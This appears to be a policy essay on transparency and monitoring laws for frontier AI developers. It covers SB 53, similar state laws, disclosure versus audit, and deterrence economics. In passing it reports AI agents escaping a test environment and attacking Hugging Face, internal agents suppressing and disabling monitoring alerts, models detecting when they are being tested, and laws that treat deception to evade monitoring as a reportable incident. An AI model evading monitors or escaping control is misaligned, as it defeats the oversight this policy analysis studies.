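# Transparency and low-cost monitoring of frontier AI developers: arguments and limits

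## What frontier developers know and outsiders do not

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments have begun to regulate them because of a few severe risks. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human direction, or escape its developer's control. Transparency rules require developers to tell governments or the public what they know about such risks. Monitoring means that someone outside the company keeps watching what it does. Much of the policy debate is about how much monitoring is possible at low cost, without a large inspectorate or a licence for every model.

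Both tools exist because a handful of companies hold the evidence. A developer tests its model before release, records how its own staff use it, logs what goes wrong, and knows what data and how much computing power went into training. Officials and academics can pay to experiment with a released model, but they cannot examine one the company has not released. Much of the expertise is also inside these companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the result an "evidence dilemma" because lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. They see disclosure as a way to produce evidence for later rules.

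In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (programs that use an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face could investigate the intrusion into its own systems, but it had no way of knowing how often OpenAI had lost control of agents elsewhere. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

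No court has tested this allegation, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as replying that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. Still, only OpenAI had the logs needed to count 80 incidents, and the state has the total because it investigated. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about those incidents.

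### Disclosure, monitoring, verification and audit

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help build a weapon. How well outsiders can check this depends on what they can do with the model.

Disclosure is information that a developer gives to the public or a government body. The developer publishes a claim about its model and, ideally, the tests behind it: which questions its staff put to the model, whether the safeguards were on, how experts graded the answers, and what score would have counted as dangerous. A biologist may then notice that the questions covered only one kind of pathogen. Disclosure also puts the developer on record, which matters if the claim later turns out to be false. But readers have no assurance that the developer ran the tests as described, or that it didn't leave out a worse result.

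Monitoring means that someone outside the company repeatedly observes what the developer does. Models change after release because developers train them further, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards. A regulator who asks every quarter for the results of the same weapons-related tests on every version of a model can find out that a claim made in March is no longer true in September, or that the company has quietly stopped running a test. But the regulator may still be relying on results the company produced itself.

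Verification means checking a claim against evidence the developer does not control, so outsiders do not have to rely on the developer's word. To test a claim that a model cannot give working instructions for making a weapon, for example, an outside laboratory could switch off the model's safeguards and ask it questions the developer has never seen. One working set of instructions would refute the claim. Repeated failures would support it but not prove it, because the laboratory would have tried only some of the possible ways of asking.

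In an audit, an independent party examines the developer against stated criteria and gives a written opinion. The auditor might ask whether the developer ran the weapons tests its policy promised, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether the managers who approved the release saw the results. These questions are mostly about process, so a developer can pass with a poor test if the criteria allow it. An auditor who reads only the documents the developer provides verifies little.

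The claim also needs to be more precise before anyone can check it, since almost any source of chemistry lessons could "help" to some degree. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) offers one way to do this. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. On this reading, the developer's claim is about how much the model adds to what a determined person could find anyway, so a test of it needs a baseline as well as a score.

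"Monitoring" can also mean system monitoring, in which developers watch their own AI systems, typically with software that reads what a model writes or does and raises an alert when something looks wrong. SB 53 uses the word in both senses. Its findings describe incident reports as a means for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond", while its list of reportable incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's own monitoring. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites an OpenAI disclosure from October 2026 that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public knows about this weakness in system monitoring because OpenAI disclosed it. To find out whether OpenAI has since fixed it, outsiders would have to monitor the company or verify the repair.

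### The documents that developers write

Most of the information that leaves a frontier developer is in four kinds of document. The broadest is the safety framework, which describes how a company identifies, measures and reduces severe risks across all its frontier models. A framework sets thresholds, such as a level of skill in biology at which a model could give serious help to an amateur, and describes the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. A reader checking the weapon claim would look here for which result counts as failing and what the company has promised to do about it. Developers write frameworks before making the decisions that the frameworks govern, and revise them from time to time. The likely readers are regulators and researchers.

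A system card describes one model's capabilities, the tests run on it and its safeguards. The developer publishes the card at or around release, and the weapon claim would normally appear in it. State laws call a similar document a transparency report, and California accepts a system card instead if it contains the required items. Since the law allows publication on the day of release, outsiders may first see the evidence when customers are already using the model.

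Incident reports go to a government body after something has gone wrong. In California, both developers and members of the public can file them with the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. Developers also send that office reports on internal deployment, meaning their use of a model inside the company. These reports matter because staff may give a model wide access to the company's code and computers before any outsider has tried it, or without ever releasing it.

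The public can read the frameworks and system cards, which describe plans and test results, but not the incident and internal-use reports, which describe problems as they arise. California exempts both kinds of confidential report from its public records law because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

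### How much companies publish

Before 2026, American developers largely decided for themselves how much to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked their choices since 2023. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks; frontier models are the most powerful of these. The index's researchers grade companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, computing power, usage policies and effects after release. Companies can prepare a transparency report for the graders and update their disclosures during grading.

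*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December, reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. Scores vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, average 81; AI21 Labs scored 66, which puts IBM in the mid-nineties. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, although all three let others download the models in question. Making a model downloadable evidently does not lead a company to disclose how it built or tested it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, rank in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five have a common incentive to avoid a low score and little incentive to earn a high one.

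The fall from 58 to about 41 probably overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 edition used revised indicators and graded some companies for the first time, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Scores also depend heavily on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the graders did considerably better. A company with a high score has published a lot, but it may still have published little about weapons tests, or published something false. The index is better evidence for the weaker claim that three years of public grading did not produce a steady rise in voluntary disclosure.

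California's legislature had reached a similar view a few months earlier. It found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened an expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standard for what developers disclose. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

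Two thresholds determine a developer's duties. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have modest duties. They must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

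Large developers must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and risks from internal use, such as the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The duty to comply gives the law most of its force because it makes previously voluntary commitments binding, though each company still chooses what to commit to.

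When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a model that stays inside the company requires no public report. For such models, large developers send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the omissions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

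A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- access to, alteration of or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, with death or bodily injury as the result
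- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

All but the last require actual harm. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised incident totals, so no official count is available yet.

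The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee in a retaliation case shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Only the attorney general can sue over breaches of the disclosure duties. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

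Legislators weakened earlier drafts of SB 53 to meet opponents' objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and replaced public risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries. Several of these points are under discussion again. OpenAI had opposed the law but now wants the state to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended testing by independent auditors, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for reporting critical incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, legislators could propose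 bills once they returned on 7 December. Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create credentials and a registry for AI auditors, but Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither requires developers to be audited.

### Other states, the EU and the White House

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was rather different before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments and signed it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the amendments brought the text close to California's SB 53. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) still found differences that could affect companies trying to comply with both. The GW Regulatory Studies Center identifies New York's oversight office as the RAISE Act's main addition.

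Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, enacted that year, as closely mirroring the other two laws. But Illinois requires independent audits of large developers, a requirement that California had dropped. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis of a de facto national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

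At the federal level there is only a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer. The accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field, Congress had several bills with mandatory duties before it in late November but had passed none.

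| Instrument | Standing | Main duties | Outside check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, later amended; takes effect January 2027 | Largely those of SB 53 | State oversight office | Gluck; GW Regulatory Studies Center; Tam |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Largely those of SB 53 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Tam |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding EU AI Act | Safety framework, a report on each model, reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | European Commission |
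| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Technical controls, internal oversight team, board committee | External auditor or evaluator, with no common appointee | Business Standard; Mascellino |

Each of the three state laws also lets developers meet some state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California this applies to incident reporting, and the federal standard need not require any report to the state.

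## The case for starting with disclosure

California, New York and Illinois all make frontier developers describe how they manage severe risks, but largely leave the developers to decide what good management is. People who defend this order, with disclosure now and binding standards later if the evidence calls for them, make five claims:

1. Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do.
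2. Nobody yet knows the right technical rules, and test methods go out of date within months.
3. Disclosure produces the evidence that better rules will need.
4. It costs little, because the largest developers already write most of the documents.
5. Once a company has published a commitment, other people can hold the company to it.

The argument also needs a sixth claim, which its defenders seldom spell out: lawmakers will act on the evidence before a severe harm occurs.

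### What Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks later they set out their points of agreement in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an essay published in *TIME* and on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They did not claim to know how far AI would advance, and noted that forecasts for the next decade ranged from a change similar to the arrival of word processing to machines more capable than humans.

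Ball and Kokotajlo's argument for transparency is mainly about democracy. The most advanced research has moved inside a few companies that rarely publish it, yet these companies say AI policy should come from democratic deliberation. Voters cannot deliberate about systems they have never heard of, and they may support harmful laws or support no response when one is needed. In the worst case, a company builds a world-changing system and only its staff and a few senior officials know. Even someone who expects AI to matter about as much as word processing can support disclosure, since publishing a document does little damage if the fears turn out to be wrong. Ball and Kokotajlo call transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win wide support.

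They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- When a company first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan, it tells the public. It discloses the fact and keeps the method to itself. The federal AI Safety Institute could release the news without naming the company.
- Companies publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, as OpenAI does in its "model spec" and Anthropic in its "constitution". Users can then tell an intended behaviour from a fault.
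- Companies publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They may redact sensitive parts. No regulator has to approve a safety case, but outside scientists can criticise it.
- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks, with the final version of SB 1047 as the starting point.

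SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and its frameworks and transparency reports serve some of the purposes of a safety case. It reflects the proposal on new capabilities less fully. That proposal was aimed most directly at powerful systems that a company builds in secret, and SB 53 requires no public report on those systems.

### Why not write the technical rules now

Anthropic, itself a developer, made the case for starting with disclosure in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025). The company estimates that agreeing on safety standards and thorough evaluation methods could take months to years, and warns that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but academics gave similar grounds a month earlier. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025),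 Bommasani, Singer and colleagues found no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities, and described current test methods as ad hoc. They also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate what they would do in ordinary use.

SB 1047 shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. In the months after the veto, much of the progress came from giving models more computing power while they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. DeepSeek's R1 also showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before.

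But SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 operations, so disclosure laws can become outdated too. Its defenders can reply that a badly placed threshold does less harm in a disclosure law, because the developer of a harmless model has to write an unnecessary report instead of losing permission to release the model. A disclosure law still fails just as a stricter one would if its threshold misses a dangerous model.

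Lawmakers also need some idea of the dangers to know what to ask about. Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* limits catastrophic risk to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to models that do significant harm by acting against the intentions of their developers and users. That definition would cover an attack by rogue agents but not a criminal who deliberately used a model to break into a bank, so a developer could comply fully without disclosing how much its model helps hackers. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were listing the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws among the risks that had gone from hypothetical to documented.

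The claim about ageing tests is a good argument for keeping particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for having no standards at all, because a legislature can set a general duty and let an agency revise the tests. SB 1047 took roughly that approach, with a duty to implement reasonable safeguards and a new board to issue guidance.

### What disclosure adds, and at what cost

Anthropic's proposal would apply only to the largest companies, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. A covered company would write and follow a safety framework, name a corporate officer responsible for it, and confirm before each release that it had implemented it. The company would also publish the framework and a system card, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

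Anthropic says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks, so a legal duty would mostly standardise existing practice and stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. But the more a company already publishes, the less a duty would burden it and the less new evidence the duty would produce. If Anthropic is right, the law would at first be useful mainly for preventing companies from disclosing less. That seems worthwhile given the uneven record of voluntary disclosure. The duty would also burden Anthropic less than it would a competitor with no framework, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but does not make it wrong.

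Fist, Khan and colleagues reach the same policy from a general rule about acting under uncertainty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they look for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. The first area they recommend is transparency about companies' use of AI to automate their own research. They are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they favour disclosure partly because it does not require settling that question first.

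The California Report, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, is probably the best example of disclosure producing evidence that lawmakers use. Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on what companies had written about their own models to show that the evidence of risk had grown. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The report came out in June, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September, only seven months after Anthropic's February system card. However, the companies had chosen what to publish, and the resulting law mostly requires them to provide more evidence.

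The same authors argue that much of this information should go to the public as well as to officials, because governments have few staff to read it and journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. Officials need the information to understand the AI they buy, and they can use it to direct limited enforcement resources at the companies whose conduct looks worst.

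### Holding a company to its word

A promise in a blog post is not legally binding. Anthropic proposes making it a civil violation for a company to make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework. Employees would then have a clear legal violation to report, so existing whistleblower protections would apply to them. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but the company would have 30 days to correct them. That grace period is reasonable for a missing document, but less reasonable for a false assurance about a model that thousands of customers are already using.

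SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to comply with their frameworks as well as describe them honestly, but someone still has to notice a breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is fair, because although a published commitment gives outsiders a standard for judging a company's conduct, they can apply it only if they can see what the company does.

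Academic defenders of disclosure largely concede this. Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as necessary for accountability but often insufficient, and they pair it with outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, an approach they call "trust but verify". The California Report therefore supports disclosure only as part of a system that also includes checks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited the report in July 2025 when it added annual audits to SB 53, though legislators later dropped the audits.

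Ziosi and colleagues apply the same approach to the law as passed. They describe SB 53 as a critical first step and want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Their endorsement is not independent of the California Report, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both documents and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the report and contributed to the other document.

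Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on its advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives developers' reports under SB 53. Carnegie lists these moves and says all three finished their work on the report beforehand. The moves show how small the pool of experts is. They don't show that the report's conclusions are wrong, but a reader may reasonably give less weight to a recommendation to trust developers when some of the people behind it went on to work for them.

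### Tobacco, oil and other precedents

Bommasani and colleagues also argue from history, though they say they do not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers. Published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for a long campaign to make the question look open. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

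The concealment clearly did harm. A duty to disclose might not have prevented much of it, because independent scientists had already published the central finding, which the companies' files would have confirmed. But disclosure could have made it harder for companies to spread doubt, since a company that had published its own results could hardly keep telling smokers that nobody knew. The tobacco case therefore supports holding companies to what they publish more than it supports the claim that only companies have the evidence.

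The energy case has the same structure. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and called a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But its internal findings matched those of academics, so a government that wanted a forecast could have got one from them. The California Report argues that third-party assessment could have led to better policy. That may be right, but the report has no comparison case in which the companies spoke openly, and third-party assessment goes further than disclosure.

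Outsiders could count lung cancer deaths and measure carbon dioxide in the air, but they cannot test an AI model that its developer has not released. If developers do keep something back, independent scientists are therefore much less likely to have found it already, and disclosure could add more than it would have in the debates on smoking or climate.

Other examples in the report support this case less well. Security researchers were writing about the weaknesses of computer networks in the 1970s, and in 1988 the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student, compromised between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers had the information they needed, but they went on treating incidents one at a time, and the weaknesses remained. The report's three success stories (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts) all rest on binding technical requirements.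 California limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and the federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. These examples show that industries can thrive under prescriptive rules, but they support disclosure only if such rules eventually follow it.

The tobacco case also suggests that an early, modest measure can block a better one. According to Bommasani and colleagues, weaker federal regulation pre-empted states' attempts at stronger rules. This danger was relevant to AI when their report appeared, because Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI regulation, as GovTech noted at the time.

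### Why SB 53 passed where SB 1047 had failed

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely, and to hire outside auditors. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would also have created a state board for frontier models and required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether customers meant to train a covered model. A developer whose model caused death or serious damage would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

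Newsom's main objections when he vetoed the bill were that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He said that focusing on large models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading, but agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), which covers a talk by Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

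The stated reasons cannot fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. That law also applies only to the largest models, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a safety framework. There was more evidence by then, but the requirements were also lighter. SB 53 has no ban on release, no new board, no duties for computing clusters and no penalties tied to the cost of training. It follows the advice of experts the governor had chosen, and requires documents that the main companies were mostly producing already. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill in July 2025, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted it amended.

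A law that defers the question of how safe AI must be can attract supporters who disagree about the answer. This is a strength when the alternative is no law, as it was in California after the veto. It also means that broad support for disclosure is weak evidence of what its supporters will accept next. ARI quotes Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

### Whether the evidence will be used in time

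The rest of the argument for starting with disclosure depends on someone acting on the disclosed evidence before a disaster. If nobody does, disclosure has mainly given developers more time to continue development.

Defenders' best reply is California's recent history. Newsom had asked for evidence, and when it arrived he endorsed much of what he had once rejected, in November 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the new recommendations include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within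 30 Days* that Newsom wants lawmakers to pass the legislation before he leaves office.

However, Newsom convened the panel behind these recommendations only after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, CalMatters reports. Companies' own accounts helped explain the attacks afterwards, but an attack on someone else's computers is hard to hide whatever the disclosure law says. The damage also fell well short of a catastrophe. If the first unmistakable sign of danger were an engineered pathogen, lawmakers who had waited for such a sign would have acted too late.

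They may also be too slow. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, capabilities would have doubled almost three times between the signing of SB 53 and the proposals to strengthen it, which legislators have yet to pass. In Washington, the obstacle may be a presidential veto rather than a lack of evidence. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, but notes that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might reach such majorities. If so, more disclosure is again the measure most likely to pass.

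Under SB 53, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025), but legislators are free to ignore them. Fist and colleagues would settle more in advance. They would specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks and give companies that pass it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. A developer's disclosure could then trigger a response that lawmakers had already agreed on, whereas under SB 53 they would have to start negotiating once the evidence came in.

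## How self-reports, informants and spot checks keep monitoring cheap

Someone has to notice when a developer breaks a published commitment, but no agency has the staff to read everything an AI company writes or records. Tax authorities have the same problem with millions of taxpayers, so they require people to file returns, punish false ones, audit a small share and listen to informants. AI laws use some of these methods and reduce the work further by not covering most companies.

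### Covering a few large companies

The cost of monitoring depends heavily on which companies the law covers. SB 53 sets its coverage by training compute (the number of operations that go into training a model) and revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose using the company's spending instead. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A regulator could identify most of them from their accounts and save its scarce technical staff for monitoring them.

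A legal threshold based on training compute is harder to administer than it looks. Some developers use one model to write training data for another, and it is unclear whether the first model's computing should count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so someone has to decide whether to count the repeated work. A model that keeps learning after release would have no final total. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect different states to answer them differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not. Companies would also have a reason to keep a model just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate training methods just to find out which companies the law covers, which would cost money without improving safety.

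Outsiders cannot always tell which developers SB 53 covers. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. Other companies may well have crossed the compute threshold without outsiders knowing. The statute partly anticipates this problem by requiring the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

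Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the risks come from the company and not from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with medicines and banking. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve it as a product. Regulators watch the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its processes fail. Frontier developers are more like banks, since they keep running and changing their models after release.

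They also reject covering only models with proven dangerous abilities, because that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Under a spending threshold, the largest companies pay for compliance and start-ups pay nothing, but the public bears the risk from any company below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law. A spending threshold works only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive. It also needs a rule to prevent a company from splitting in two to stay below the threshold. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, whereas the sample statute refers only to "an individual or entity".

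### Making companies report on themselves

Self-reporting moves the cost of gathering information to the company that already has it. The regulator specifies what it wants to know, the company collects the facts and submits a statement, and the regulator checks only some of what it receives. This depends on penalties for false statements and for failing to report, since a company with bad news could otherwise stay silent. SB 53 includes both penalties.

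A reporting duty can also make a case easier to prove. Without one, a prosecutor who believes that a company took a reckless risk with a new model may have to show what a careful company would have done, which experts will dispute. If the company had to report that it ran a particular weapons test on the version it released, the prosecutor can compare the report with the test logs.

This works only for specific statements, because a vague one such as "we take a rigorous approach to biological risk" is hard to prove false. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes, but it also means the state may need to find out what the company's managers knew at the time, usually from internal messages or a witness.

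### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. For a company that cares only about average profit, this gives a simple condition for compliance:

**p × F ≥ G**

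Here *p* is the chance of being caught and penalised, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Becker saw that a regulator could use this to save money. If it halves the chance of detection and doubles the fine, the expected penalty stays the same and enforcement costs less. In principle, it could keep doing this until it inspected almost no one.

In an invented case, ten developers could each save $20 million a year by skipping safety tests they have promised to run. An inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always reveals skipped tests. The last column of the table shows what happens if the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53.

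| Companies inspected each year | Cost to the regulator | Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter | Expected penalty with a $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 million | 100% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 5 | $10 million | 50% | $40 million | $500,000 |
| 1 | $2 million | 10% | $200 million | $100,000 |

Without a cap on fines, the regulator can inspect one company instead of ten, save $18 million and deter just as well, provided it can impose a fine of $200 million. With the cap, even inspecting every company fails to deter, because a company gains $20 million and expects to lose $1 million. Cutting inspections then weakens deterrence further, since the regulator cannot raise the fine to compensate.

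Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that Becker did not formally consider limits on fines. In their version, higher fines can make up for less monitoring only until the fine equals the offender's wealth, because nobody can pay more than they have. For a rich company under a law like SB 53, the fine will usually reach the statutory cap long before that.

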